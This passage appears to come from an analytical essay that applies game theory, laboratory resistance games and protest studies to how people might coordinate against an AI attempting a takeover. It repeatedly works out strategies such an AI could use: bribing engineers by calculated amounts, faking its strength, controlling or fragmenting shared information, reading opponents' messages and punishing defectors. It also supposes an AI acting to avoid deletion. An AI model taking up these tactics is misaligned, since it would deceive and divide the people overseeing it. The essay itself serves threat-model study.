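The AI could also offer the two engineers different amounts. Resisting is then risk-dominant if the confidence levels they need add up to less than 100%. An engineer offered 40 needs 62.5% and one offered 20 needs 23%, about 85% in total, so resisting is still risk-dominant. To change that with one offer fixed at 20, the AI would have to raise the other to about 48. The total of 68 is almost the same as the 67 needed with two equal offers. Leaving one engineer out altogether doesn't work, because in this example someone with no offer resists whatever her colleague does,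 and he would then want 62.5 to betray her.

### How doubt about the AI's strength removes an equilibrium

The confidence the engineers need doesn't determine what they will do, because the model so far doesn't specify how much confidence they have. At b = 40, each does best to do what they expect the other to do, so mutual loyalty and mutual betrayal are both equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found a way to choose between such equilibria in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They used a "global game", in which each player gets a slightly inaccurate private impression of the payoffs.

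Morris and Shin (2000) explain the method with two investors in their survey *Global Games*. Their example fits the engineers if the uncertain quantity is the AI's strength, *a*. Resisting together is worth 100 − *a* to each, resisting alone is worth −*a*, and defecting is worth 0 whatever the other does. If *a* is below 0, resisting is better whatever the other does, and if it is above 100, defecting is. In between, the game is a stag hunt, and each engineer needs to be *a* per cent confident that the other will resist. If both engineers knew *a*, and knew that the other knew it, there would be two equilibria at every strength between 0 and 100.

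Suppose instead that each engineer makes her own estimate of a, with an error whose standard deviation is 5 points, and that neither knew anything about a beforehand. An engineer with an estimate above 100 defects, whatever she expects of her colleague. One with an estimate of 95 would need to be 95% confident that her colleague won't defect. But his estimate differs from hers by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 7, so there is a 24% chance that it is above 100, in which case he will defect. She can therefore be at most 76% confident in him, so she defects too.

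The same reasoning applies to every estimate above about 91. Her colleague can work this out, and she knows that he can, so each expects the other to defect above 91. That rules out resisting above 84, which rules it out above 78, then above 74, and so on. At the low end, someone who estimates the strength as below 0 resists in any case, so people with estimates below 9 can be confident enough that others will resist to do so themselves, then those below 16, 22 and 26. The two processes meet at 50. An engineer whose estimate is exactly 50 thinks her colleague's is as likely to be higher as lower, so she is 50% confident that he will resist, which is the confidence she needs to resist herself.

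In the one remaining equilibrium, people resist if they think the AI is weaker than 50 and defect if they think it is stronger. Against an AI of strength 60 they nearly always defect, although resisting together would be worth 40 to each of them. Better evidence doesn't help, because if the errors were a tenth of the size, each step of the argument would be shorter but the steps would still end at 50. Van Damme and Carlsson proved more generally that in games with two players and two choices, players have to follow risk dominance as the errors shrink towards zero. By this logic the engineers hold out at b = 20 and sell out at b = 40, and the AI has no reason to offer much more than 33.

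The argument works only if people think extreme cases are possible at both ends. With a reward of 20, an engineer will not resist alone unless she has more than a 30% chance of winning alone. If both engineers are certain that a lone resister's chance is 20%, neither will ever think the AI weak enough to resist alone. The reasoning then cannot start from the bottom, and joint defection remains an equilibrium however easily two resisters could win. The possibility that a few people think the AI weak enough to fight alone therefore affects everyone else's calculations, even if the AI isn't that weak.

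### Treating every turnout as equally likely

Hardly anyone facing a takeover would reason endlessly about what others think, but Morris and Shin show that a much simpler rule leads to the same choices, in games with two or many people. A person estimates the AI's strength from her own evidence, treats every possible share of other people resisting, from none to all, as equally likely, and picks the choice that is better on average. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed giving equal probabilities to unknown events. The rule works because someone whose estimate is right at the cutoff between resisting and not resisting can't tell whether it is higher or lower than most people's. Further from the cutoff, her beliefs about turnout should be different, but the rule still gives the right answer.

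In the strike described earlier, striking is worth −40 + 100x and working is worth 20 + 10x when a share x of the others strike. If every value of x is equally likely, striking is worth 10 on average and working is worth 25. Workers who follow the rule therefore stay at work and get 20 each, although all of them would prefer a full strike, which is worth 60. Because both payoffs change linearly with x, workers who follow the rule strike only if the tipping point is below 50%, and here it is 67%. Making striking worth 15 more would lower the tipping point to 50%.

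When success depends on reaching a threshold, the rule gives a simple formula. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a model of this type to coups. People who join a successful coup gain something, people who join a failed one lose something, and those who stay out get zero. If toppling the ruler takes a share s of the potential participants and every turnout is equally likely, an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − s. With good private information, people therefore take part when

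$$s<\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}}.$$

If success is as good for people as failure is bad, they will bring down any ruler who can be overthrown by fewer than half of them. If an AI could make failure three times as bad as success is good, it would be safe unless a quarter of them were enough to overthrow it.

The gain in this formula must go only to participants, but people who took no part would also be freed from the AI. The formula therefore fits officers who expect posts in the next government better than it fits the general public.

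A group that resists no matter what can make it possible to overthrow a stronger regime. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds committed partisans to a model in which attacking has a fixed cost whether or not it succeeds. If that cost is 0.6 of the value of success, a population without partisans overthrows any regime that less than 40% of people can bring down. If a fifth of the population is committed, and the others know it, the threshold rises to 52%. It rises by 12 points rather than 20 because, at the cutoff, 40% of the committed people would have attacked anyway.

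### What public news does

So far every estimate has been private. Morris and Shin also give everyone a public report on the AI's strength, such as an official assessment that everyone knows the others have read. The report changes both what people think of the AI and what they expect others to do.

Suppose the engineers' cutoff is 50, their private estimates err by about 5 points, and a public report that errs by about 15 puts the AI's strength at 50. If the report put the strength one point higher, an engineer would need a private estimate about a tenth of a point lower to think the AI as strong as before. To be equally willing to resist, she would need one about two points lower, because she knows that her colleague has seen the same bad news. It is therefore rational for the engineers to give the report 19 times the weight that its accuracy alone would justify.

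A report can matter even when it has practically no effect on anyone's opinion of the strength. Morris and Shin consider a case where this happens because private estimates are so much better than the report. If the report puts the strength at 67, each person still expects the others to have slightly worse news than she has, so the cutoff falls. Morris and Shin put the new cutoff at the equivalent of 30 on this scale, but their own equation gives about 43, a smaller but still real effect.

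They cite evidence from outside the theory by the economist Michael Chwe, who studied advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Advertisers pay more per viewer for a very large audience, and Chwe found that those who pay the premium sell products people want partly because others have them, such as computers and beer, rather than products like batteries. Viewers of a huge broadcast know that everybody else saw the advertisement.

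If the public report is accurate enough, the second equilibrium returns. When private errors are 5 points and the report puts the AI's strength at 50, a public error of 12 points is small enough. A sufficiently precise report also makes joint resistance possible again against an AI of strength 70, where private evidence alone would have led to defection. The same report would make joint defection possible against an AI of strength 30, so publicity does not always help the resisters. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, argues that personalised news feeds destroy such shared signals without any censor, since each person sees a screen chosen for her. An AI of middling strength would have good reason to prefer a world in which people may be well informed and still not know what anyone else has been told.

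If the engineers told each other their estimates, they would face the same difficulty as with promises to resist, because a defector gains if her colleague resists. At b = 20, she gets T = 36 if the colleague resists and P = 20 if the colleague also defects. Morris and Shin find that full honesty breaks down in such cases, although the players may still share some useful information.

### Making the AI look stronger

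In a game with a cutoff, a small change in beliefs can change the outcome. Suppose the AI's real strength is 45 and both engineers estimate it accurately, so they resist. If the AI could secretly add 10 points to each estimate, for example by faking a backup generator, both would see 55 and defect. A real generator might also deter them without ever running. In Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks, when speculators have precise information, a central bank's extra foreign reserves make an attack less likely only by changing what speculators expect of one another. The extra reserves never defeat an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

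People who know that the AI inflates its strength by 10 points can subtract them. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models citizens who understand that their rulers use propaganda but are uncertain how strong the regime is. The model still has a single equilibrium. If the number of signals is fixed and each signal is precise enough, the regime is harder to overthrow. Adding signals helps the citizens if it also makes manipulation more expensive, except where a regime can control many signals for little more than it costs to control a few.

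An AI may fit that exception. A ministry that wants to shape ten thousand channels needs many censors, while an AI might write for all of them with little extra effort. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulates an online influence campaign run by agents based on language models. Given minimal information about one another, the agents coordinated almost as strongly as when they discussed strategy together. A simulation can't show how real readers would react, but it suggests that supervision need not take most of the effort.

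In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, the regime pushes everybody's signal up, an opposition leader pushes it down, and citizens take what they see at face value. Neither side spends anything on communication when the regime is so strong or so weak that the result is settled. A regime on the verge of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, while the opposition leader spends money on counter-propaganda, and spends more when citizens have better private information.

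The regime's silence depends on an assumption that would probably fail for an AI. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, the regime's payoff from holding on is its strength minus the size of the attack, so a regime that barely survives gains almost nothing over one that steps down. An AI that expects its opponents to delete it would still have its existence at stake at that point, and would presumably keep talking. Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge that the assumption that citizens are naive favours propaganda on both sides.

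Visible action to deter resistance can also backfire. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a policymaker who can first take a step that makes an attack less attractive. When people's private information is fairly poor, this helps a strong policymaker and harms a weak one. If an AI suddenly doubled its offer to the engineers, they would need more confidence in one another to resist, but they might also suspect that the AI was worried.

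### Objections to relying on a single cutoff

Whether there is a single cutoff depends on how information reaches people. In their slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin themselves list the criticism that uniqueness depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones, and that public market prices may bring back several equilibria. In a real takeover, a citywide power cut or an empty police station would be a public signal, but nobody would know how precise the public and private signals were.

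For games with more than two people or two choices, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that one outcome survives as the errors vanish, provided that each person becomes more willing to act when others do. Which outcome survives can depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a model of a currency attack with one large trader and many small ones, where the result depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed. A government that resists alongside its citizens might resemble the large trader.

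*Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* gives a partial answer by replacing the random errors with people who decide how much to find out. If they can't perfectly distinguish situations that are almost identical, there is again one equilibrium as information becomes easy to get, and people again act as if every turnout were equally likely. The uniform rule therefore depends less on one convenient assumption about errors, but the difficulty about public news remains.

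Experimenters disagree about whether people behave this way. According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, the approach has strong experimental support. Baker and colleagues cite a more recent paper by Frank Heinemann that found only limited support, and another in which a model of people who reason only a step or two ahead fit the results better. Such people would stop partway from 100 down to 50, so an AI of strength 60 might still meet some resistance. Their behaviour would also depend more on their first guess about others, so rumour would matter more.

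The most serious difficulty for this application is that the AI may choose the signals. All the cutoffs above depend on evidence about the AI that it does not wholly supply. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) models a regime's defender who can commit to any policy for informing potential attackers and uses it to break up their coordination. *Informational Puts* (2024) proves that a policymaker who is people's only source of information can steer a coordination game that unfolds over time along the path it prefers. A version of the result holds when people can also see whether the regime has survived so far.

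Someone with that control wouldn't need a bribe as large as 33. But an AI known to have deceived its developers would struggle to commit to any policy for informing people, and the engineers might reasonably ignore what it told them. The AI would do better to let them collect true evidence from instruments it had chosen, or to keep each engineer unsure what the other had seen.

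## Laboratory games of resistance to a leader

So far the payoffs have been illustrative, and the engineers have always made the choice that was best for them. In laboratory experiments, people play for real money and don't always choose what would earn them the most. The experiments closest to the engineers' problem use a game that the political scientist Barry Weingast devised in the 1990s. He wanted to explain how citizens can stop a ruler from seizing their property when he can buy the support of some with what he takes from others. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014), the economists Cason and Mui had people play this game in groups of three.

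### One leader and two responders

In each period, the leader leaves both responders alone, robs both, or robs one and shares the proceeds with the other. The responders see what he has done, and each decides whether to challenge him without knowing what the other will do. A responder who challenges loses 1 point whether or not the challenge works. A seizure fails only if both responders challenge it, and the leader then gets nothing. Robbing a responder takes 6 points from her, of which the leader gets 3 and the other 3 are lost. If he robs only one responder, he gives 1 of his 3 points to the other.

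The table gives the payoffs to the leader, responder A and responder B, in that order.

| The leader | Both give in | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs A and pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the leader robs both, each responder has R = 7, T = P = 2 and S = 1. This is an easy stag hunt, because a responder needs only one-in-six confidence that the other will resist to make resisting worthwhile. The leader gets 12 if the responders fail to unite and 0 if they succeed, compared with a safe 6 for leaving them alone, so robbing both gives him a higher average payoff only if they unite less than half the time.

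If the leader robs A and pays B, A's payoffs stay the same, but B now has R = 7, T = P = 9 and S = 8. B does better to give in whatever A does, and she prefers the seizure to succeed. A is therefore in a stag hunt and B is in deadlock. A can work out that B will give in, so A gives in too. A one-point bribe removes any common interest in resisting, and the leader gains on average from attempting the seizure unless both players resist more than a quarter of such attempts.

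Such a small bribe works because B has lost nothing to the leader. An engineer who takes the AI's reward, however, will also live under its rule if it wins. Weingast's game therefore fits best where an AI harms some people and spares others. If everyone's freedom were at stake, the favoured person would probably be less willing to collaborate than she is in the game.

### How dislike of the leader changes the game

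If players cared only about their own points, no favoured responder would ever challenge. Some of them do, and Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that certain people resent a leader who robs others and are less satisfied the more he earns. In the simplest case of their formula, such a person subtracts w times the leader's payoff from her own after a seizure. The leader gets 8 if he robs one responder successfully and 0 if he fails, so B's payoffs become

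$$R=7\qquad\qquad T=P=9-8w\qquad\qquad S=8-8w.$$

Once w is above 1/4, R is greater than T and P, and B is in a stag hunt. She passes from deadlock to the stag hunt without a prisoner's dilemma in between because T and P are equal. At w = 0.3 she needs to be 71% confident that A will challenge, and at w = 0.5 only 33%. The points on the screen haven't changed, so this illustrates Sen's distinction between material payoffs and preferences.

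A doesn't know whether B feels this way. But A loses only 1 point by challenging alone and gains 5 by challenging with B, so she should take the risk if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will join her. Both giving in is still an equilibrium, though, and two people who both want to stop the leader may fail because neither expects the other to try.

Evidence for such preferences came from an earlier experiment with the one-shot game, in which players did not keep the same partners. If everyone is selfish, promises cannot affect the result, because everyone knows that a favoured responder will give in. Yet Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders left both responders alone 7% of the time when responders could not communicate, and 25 to 37% of the time when they could exchange non-binding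 messages. In a 2010 working paper, Rigdon and Smith replicated the finding that communication reduces seizures. According to Cason and Mui, their new treatments gave further evidence that social preferences matter in this game.

These results show that something besides points affects the choice, but they do not show that it is dislike of the leader. A favoured responder might instead feel sorry for the victim or want to keep a promise. Cason and Mui say their main conclusions hold for any preferences that make such a responder want the seizure to fail. The motive would matter a good deal if the leader were an AI, because sympathy for a colleague would still apply, while resentment of someone else's earnings might not.

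### What leaders and responders did

The 2012 study had 378 participants in six treatments where groups stayed together for more than one period. Cason and Mui compared them with 144 people from the earlier one-shot sessions, who got new partners at random every period. The participants were mostly students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, and each kept the role of leader or responder throughout.

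Leaders seldom tried to rob both responders. Nearly half of their attempts came in the first ten periods, and the responders united against 69% of those. At that rate, robbing both earns a leader 3.7 points on average, well below the 6 from doing nothing. These failures discouraged further attempts, and in 95.5% of seizures after the tenth period, the leader robbed one responder and paid the other.

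The next table covers period 21 onwards, when players were experienced. Seizures are the percentage of periods in which the leader robbed anyone. Joint resistance is the percentage of attempts to split the pair that both responders challenged. Where messages were possible, each responder could privately tell the other what she intended to choose. The leader knew they could do this but couldn't read the messages.

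| Grouping | Seizures, no messages | Seizures, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every period | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| Same group for 50 periods | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |
| Same group for 8 periods | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Same group, with a one in eight chance of ending after each period | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |

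Within a single period, a leader profits from robbing one responder unless the two responders resist together more than 25% of the time, and most of these rates of joint resistance were no higher than that. Leaders still held back in many periods, which suggests that they cared about later periods or expected more resistance than they would have met.

Sessions varied widely around the averages. Among groups that stayed together for 50 periods and could exchange messages, leaders robbed someone in 10% of periods in one session and in 94.4% in another. A game with two equilibria can produce such a spread even when the players are similar, because some groups reach the good equilibrium early and others never do.

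### Why playing repeatedly helped so little

Weingast expected repetition to protect the responders. In his equilibrium, both challenge every seizure, and if either ever fails to challenge one, cooperation ends and the leader robs both from then on. A favoured responder who challenges earns 7 points instead of 9 now, but avoids losing 6 in every later period. Even a selfish responder should challenge if the chance of another period is more than a quarter. In the groups whose games ended at random, that chance was seven in eight, but leaders still robbed someone 87.9% of the time when the responders could not communicate.

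Cason and Mui point out that a leader can also choose his victim based on who has challenged him before. He can rob A and pay B, and if B challenges him, he can rob B next time and pay A. If A turns out to be selfish and accepts the payment, B becomes the permanent victim because she helped A. A favoured responder who would like to stop the leader may therefore decide not to challenge him unless she is fairly sure that her partner would challenge him for her sake.

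Leaders did behave like this. In one set of eight-period games, the leader robbed someone in at least six periods. In nine of those games, only the favoured responder challenged in the first period, and the leader then targeted her in eight of the nine. In thirteen others, both responders challenged in the first period, and the leader then targeted the favoured one in ten. These are small numbers from games that went badly for the responders, but a statistical analysis of the repeated treatments also found that leaders were much more likely to switch targets after a favoured responder had challenged them.

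Cason and Mui tested whether the threat of this punishment held favoured responders back by running the eight-period game again with the same points and roles, but with the computer shuffling the responders' labels every period. The leader could still see that somebody had challenged him, but in the next period he could not tell which of the two it was. Favoured responders then challenged 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. In games of the same length, private messages raised joint resistance only to 16.0%.

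The result suggests that some people who appear loyal to a powerful leader are only afraid of being the next victim, and it gives some idea of how many. An AI could likewise punish a collaborator who changed sides, if it could identify her. If it can't tell which of its helpers failed to support it, it can withdraw its rewards from all of them, but then it loses the loyal ones too.

Resistance was also more common early in a game. In the random-length games with messages, responders jointly challenged 33.0% of attempts in the first three periods and 16.3% afterwards. Cason and Mui think the rate fell because groups that resisted successfully stopped being targets, and so dropped out of the later figures, while groups that failed gave up. In 30 eight-period games, the leader tried to split the pair but later left them alone in at least half the periods, including the last. The favoured responder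 had challenged him in 26 of these games.

### Whose promise matters

Responders in the message treatments could say only which of two options they intended to choose, but who sent the message mattered a great deal. The table combines the four message treatments and covers only attempts to split the pair.

| Who said she would resist | Number of attempts | Attempts that both challenged |
|---|---|---|
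| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the favoured responder | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Joint resistance did not exceed 4% in any treatment when the favoured responder had not signalled that she would resist. She learned almost nothing from the victim's promise alone, because every victim would like help. The favoured responder's promise distinguished those who wanted to stop the leader from those who were content with their extra point.

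Her promise was believable partly because a selfish favoured responder in Weingast's game gets 9 points whether or not the victim challenges, so she has no reason to lie. The engineers do have a reason to lie, because T exceeds P for them, so their messages to each other would deserve less trust than those in the experiment. Even in the experiment, 41% of attempts succeeded after both responders had said they would resist.

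Messages also reduced useless sacrifices, in which only one of the two victims challenged the leader, from 28–42% of attempts to 22–29%, depending on the treatment. Their effect was largest at the start of the 50-period games, where joint resistance rose from 25.0% to 80.6%. But only 18 groups played under each rule, and all of them had 49 more periods to gain from an early success. Engineers who will get only one chance to cut the power have less reason to resist, because they have no later periods in which to benefit from having shown each other that they are willing to.

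The messages in these games were hidden from the leader. When Cason and Mui let leaders read them in the 2007 experiment, responders wrote different things, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to rob. Communication therefore helps responders partly because it is private. An AI that could read its opponents' messages would know whom to pay and whom to punish before anyone had acted.

Free conversation had a much stronger effect than a choice between two fixed messages. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance rose from 15% with the more restricted messages to 58% when responders could write whatever they liked. Most of the gain came from writing freely, not from having several chances to state an intention. Victims joined the conversation sooner and wrote more, while favoured responders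 more often proposed giving in. With joint resistance at 58%, a leader who robs one responder can expect only about 3.4 points, so he would earn more by leaving both alone.

### Groups as players, and a different kind of overthrow

Engineers often make decisions in teams, and governments and companies nearly always do. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each individual player with a group. Groups resisted as often as individual responders and robbed as often as individual leaders, and communication again helped to deter robbery. This makes it a little safer to apply the individual results to organisations. But the groups were a few students meeting for an afternoon, without a hierarchy, a budget or a boss who might have accepted a separate offer.

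*Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2020) studies leaders who can choose how much to share. Players meet in pairs and earn money only if one claims a resource and the other concedes it. A ranking drawn by lottery determines who should claim. Everyone gains from following it, but those at the top gain the most. In some treatments, enough disobedience by the others forces a new lottery, and in some, high-ranking players can give part of their earnings to the rest. A selfish but far-sighted elite would give just enough to keep its position.

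On average, high-ranking players shared no more when others could overthrow them, although overthrows happened repeatedly and cost them a lot of money. Some groups became stable in the second half of the experiment because an earlier overthrow had happened to put already generous people at the top, not because the elite had learned to share. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ryvkin and Semykina in which citizens could replace a democracy with an autocrat who promised equality but could take everything from them. Citizens were more likely to do so when inequality was high.

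These human elites offered too little, and an AI that had estimated people's payoffs might not make the same mistake. The leader in Weingast's game can't offer more, because the bribe is fixed at 1 point. If he could give the favoured responder 2 of the 3 points, he would still get 7, more than the 6 he gets for leaving everyone alone. She would then get 10 from a successful seizure, and would prefer to stop him only if her w were above 3/7, instead of 1/4. Some of the favoured responders who challenged the leader might have accepted a larger bribe.

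### Small stakes and a human leader

Participants at Purdue typically earned between 25 and 40 dollars for about 50 periods, so a point was worth about ten cents, and a favoured responder who helped to defeat the leader gave up about twenty cents. Many people will pay that much to stop someone they think is behaving badly, but this is little evidence of how many would turn down a house, or safety for their children, to do the same. The victim's stakes were also small. Larger stakes would make both responders more serious, but the favoured one would have more to lose by acting on principle.

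Responders also gave up few points to challenge the leader relative to what a challenge protected. If a challenge takes c points from each challenger and the other payoffs are unchanged, responders whom the leader has robbed must each be c/6 confident that the other will join. If they gave up 3 points, they would need to be 50% confident, and if they gave up 5, about 83%. The 69% rate of joint resistance shows that people can solve a stag hunt when they lose almost nothing by being let down. It would be a mistake to expect the same from engineers who could go to prison or die if their colleague didn't join them.

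The instructions avoided words such as "rob" and "resist". The leader was called "Person 1" and chose an "earnings square", and the responders chose X or Y. Neutral wording keeps people from acting out the part they think the experimenter wants. It also removes the talk of betrayal and duty that surrounds a real struggle. That talk could make some people braver and others more frightened, so it is hard to guess whether the experiment overstates or understates real resistance.

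The game has only two responders, and resistance needs both, so it can't show the free riding that is possible in larger groups. If resistance in a larger group needs nearly everyone, the leader has more people he could pay to break it. A leader who can replace people also has less to fear from any one person's conscience, but the laboratory leader could not replace a responder.

The leaders were students, and some of them learned only by trial and error that robbing both responders was unprofitable. An AI might have worked that out in advance and denied its opponents those early successes. It could also write to the responders, which the leaders in the 2012 study could not do. But people might find it easier to turn down a machine's offer than a person's, or care more about defeating a machine if they believed it threatened everyone.

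Apparently nobody has published a version of Weingast's game with an AI as the leader, and Mui's list of publications, as of July 2026, includes no later experiment with the game. It would be cheap to run one in which a language model plays the leader and only half of the responders know this. If the favoured responders who know are less willing to give up points to stop the leader than those who don't, then the resentment that turned deadlock into a stag hunt in these experiments depends on believing that the leader is human.

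## Protests and coalitions against rising powers

Outside the laboratory there is no table of payoffs, so it is harder to tell which game people are playing. But researchers can change people's expectations of how many others will protest and then see who turns out. Expecting more people to resist makes someone more willing to join them in a stag hunt and less willing in chicken.

### The Hong Kong march of 2016

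Britain handed Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, and for years afterwards opponents of Communist Party rule marched on the anniversary. A large turnout could change policy, as in 2003, when about half a million people marched and the government withdrew a national security bill. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 march to study how people respond to news of others' plans to take part.

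A week before the march, students at a Hong Kong university said whether they planned to go. They also guessed what share of the students in the study planned to go and what share would go, and they earned a small bonus for a guess within two percentage points. Of the students, 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and let everyone guess again what share would go. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students said whether they had gone.

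Recording the first guesses was essential because the same news pushes people in opposite directions. A student who guessed 5% learns that the march is more popular than she thought, while one who guessed 40% learns that it is less popular. The average effect could be zero even if everyone reacted.

| First guess about others' plans | Told the true figure? | Students | Marched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
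| Too low | No | 288 | 10 | 3.5% |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 | 7.3% |

Among students who had guessed too low, the news raised the turnout they expected by about 4.5 points and lowered their own chance of marching by 2.1 points. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points and raised their chance of marching by 6.4 points. Across both groups, each extra point of expected turnout made a student about 0.55 points less likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues advise against reading the 0.55 figure literally, because the news also changed what students expected of the rest of the city.

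Only 37 students in the sample marched, and the larger effect rests on comparing 18 of 248 students with one of 113. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference among students who had guessed too low is only marginally so. Attendance was also self-reported. To test whether students would lie about politics, the researchers asked some of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, then compared the answers with direct ones. Students hid their support for violence but not their support for independence, so they probably had little reason to hide a peaceful march. A student who wanted to please the researchers after they told her that marching was popular would have claimed to have marched, but students who were told this were less likely to report marching.

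Many recent models of protest assume that people join more readily when they expect others to, as in a stag hunt. The students joined less readily when they expected others to. That doesn't prove they were playing chicken, because at least 92% of every group stayed home, and most of them would presumably have done so whatever turnout they expected. The chicken pattern, marching if few others will and staying home if many will, fits the small minority whose choice depended on expected turnout.

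Others' resistance can make people less willing to resist in a prisoner's dilemma too. In the engineers' version, greed was 6 and fear was 10. If the AI punishes organised groups harder than individuals, so that resisting together lowers each engineer's payoff by 15 instead of 10, greed rises to 11 and fear stays at 10. A colleague's resistance now makes an engineer slightly less willing to resist. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because she does better to defect whatever her colleague does, but both would be better off if both resisted than if both defected.

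Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for what the students did. First, a march may need a certain number of people to impress the government and keep the movement alive, and once enough are coming, one more person adds little. Students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even compared with others who shared their politics. Second, a larger march may be more dangerous. The students thought it was more likely to win democratic institutions, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Third, turning up to a small march is a clearer sign of commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they thought had friends who were more strongly anti-authoritarian than the friends of marchers who were told nothing about turnout. This evidence is the weakest of the three, since it compares 18 marchers with 11.

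They do not claim that all protests work this way. The July march was an annual event that the government largely tolerated, so a small turnout one year did not end the movement. They expect people to be more willing to join when others do in a single decisive contest, such as the Arab Spring, that ends with either the regime toppled or its opponents crushed. Where any protest is illegal, a crackdown is certain, and a bigger crowd only lowers each protester's risk. An attempted AI takeover sounds much more like these cases than like an annual march. The effect might also reverse within the Hong Kong march at a different level of turnout, just as the gap between Schelling's two payoff lines can widen over one range and narrow over another.

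### Does turnout breed turnout?

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, adapted the Hong Kong design for the global climate strike of September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, of whom 11% took part in their local event. Again, people became less likely to go when they learned that more others planned to attend than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Each extra percentage point of turnout that a person expected reduced their own chance of going by about 0.67 points.

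In the raw data, people who expected a large turnout were slightly more likely to march than people who expected a small one, perhaps because enthusiasts both go to protests and expect others to go. An ordinary survey would therefore have wrongly suggested a stag hunt. The negative effect of expected turnout appears only when the researchers isolate the change in expectations caused by the random news.

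In Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023), researcher Grischa Perino says that some people dislike crowds and full trains, while others stay at home when they think the protest will be big enough without them. Only the second group is free riding. People in the first group find protesting more unpleasant as numbers grow, however much they care about the cause.

*Political Activists as Free-Riders* finds the same pattern in canvassing, which is less public than marching. During a national election, researchers told a European party's canvassers how many of their colleagues intended to canvass. Those who had underestimated the number then canvassed less.

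Research on German rallies suggests that whether a high expected turnout encourages or discourages people can depend on who is protesting. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) held rallies in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and left-wing groups organised counterprotests. Beforehand, researchers recruited likely protesters from both sides through Facebook and showed each person either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout. Compared with people shown a low forecast for their own side's rally, AfD supporters shown a high one were about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, while left-wing respondents were about 6 points more likely. The forecast for the other side's rally made no clear difference to either group. These results mostly reflect stated intentions, since few respondents sent the photograph that would have proved they went.

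The left-wing protests had music, and supporters described the atmosphere as fun. Participants also had more friends in the movement, and their cause was more widely approved of. A bigger crowd may therefore have made protesting more enjoyable for them, while a bigger AfD crowd mostly made each supporter less necessary. These explanations came after the results, but they suggest that people in the same city can respond in opposite ways to the same kind of news.

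Friends seem to affect turnout differently from strangers. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in Hong Kong in which researchers offered a random group of students HK$350 to attend the 2017 march and help estimate the size of the crowd. The offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no payment, those students were still about 5 points more likely to march than the others. The researchers also varied the share of each group of classmates who received the offer. The lasting effect appeared where at least half of a group had received it, and students in those groups made more new politically active friends, though their political opinions hardly changed.

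Felipe González, an economist, studied the Chilean student protests of 2011 and also found that people were more likely to take part when their peers did. But a student whose friends are protesting learns when and where to go, hears complaints about the government, and enjoys the company. Cantoni and colleagues point out that studies of peers measure all of these effects together. Their own design, and the German experiments that randomise news or forecasts about turnout, come much closer to isolating the effect of expecting others to act, but they provide less evidence about what happens when a close friend decides to go.

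Two engineers who have worked together for years are more like the classmates than like the strangers in the climate surveys. A night shift whose members know each other well might therefore cooperate even if the general public free-rides.

### Fight, stand aside or join the conqueror

A conqueror can pay for help, whereas the Hong Kong government did not pay students to stay at home. States that face a conqueror are therefore closer to the engineers' position than the students were. Scholars of international relations distinguish three responses to such a threat: balancing (joining others against it), buck-passing (leaving the fighting to others) and bandwagoning (joining the stronger side).

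The engineers' model treats everyone who doesn't resist as a defector, but standing aside and joining the AI have different payoffs. In the earlier example of chicken, an engineer whose colleague resists gets 70 by resisting too and 76 by joining the AI. If she does neither, she also gets 70, because she receives no reward and bears no cost. A penalty for collaborators could deter her from joining, but she would still have no reason to prefer resisting to staying neutral.

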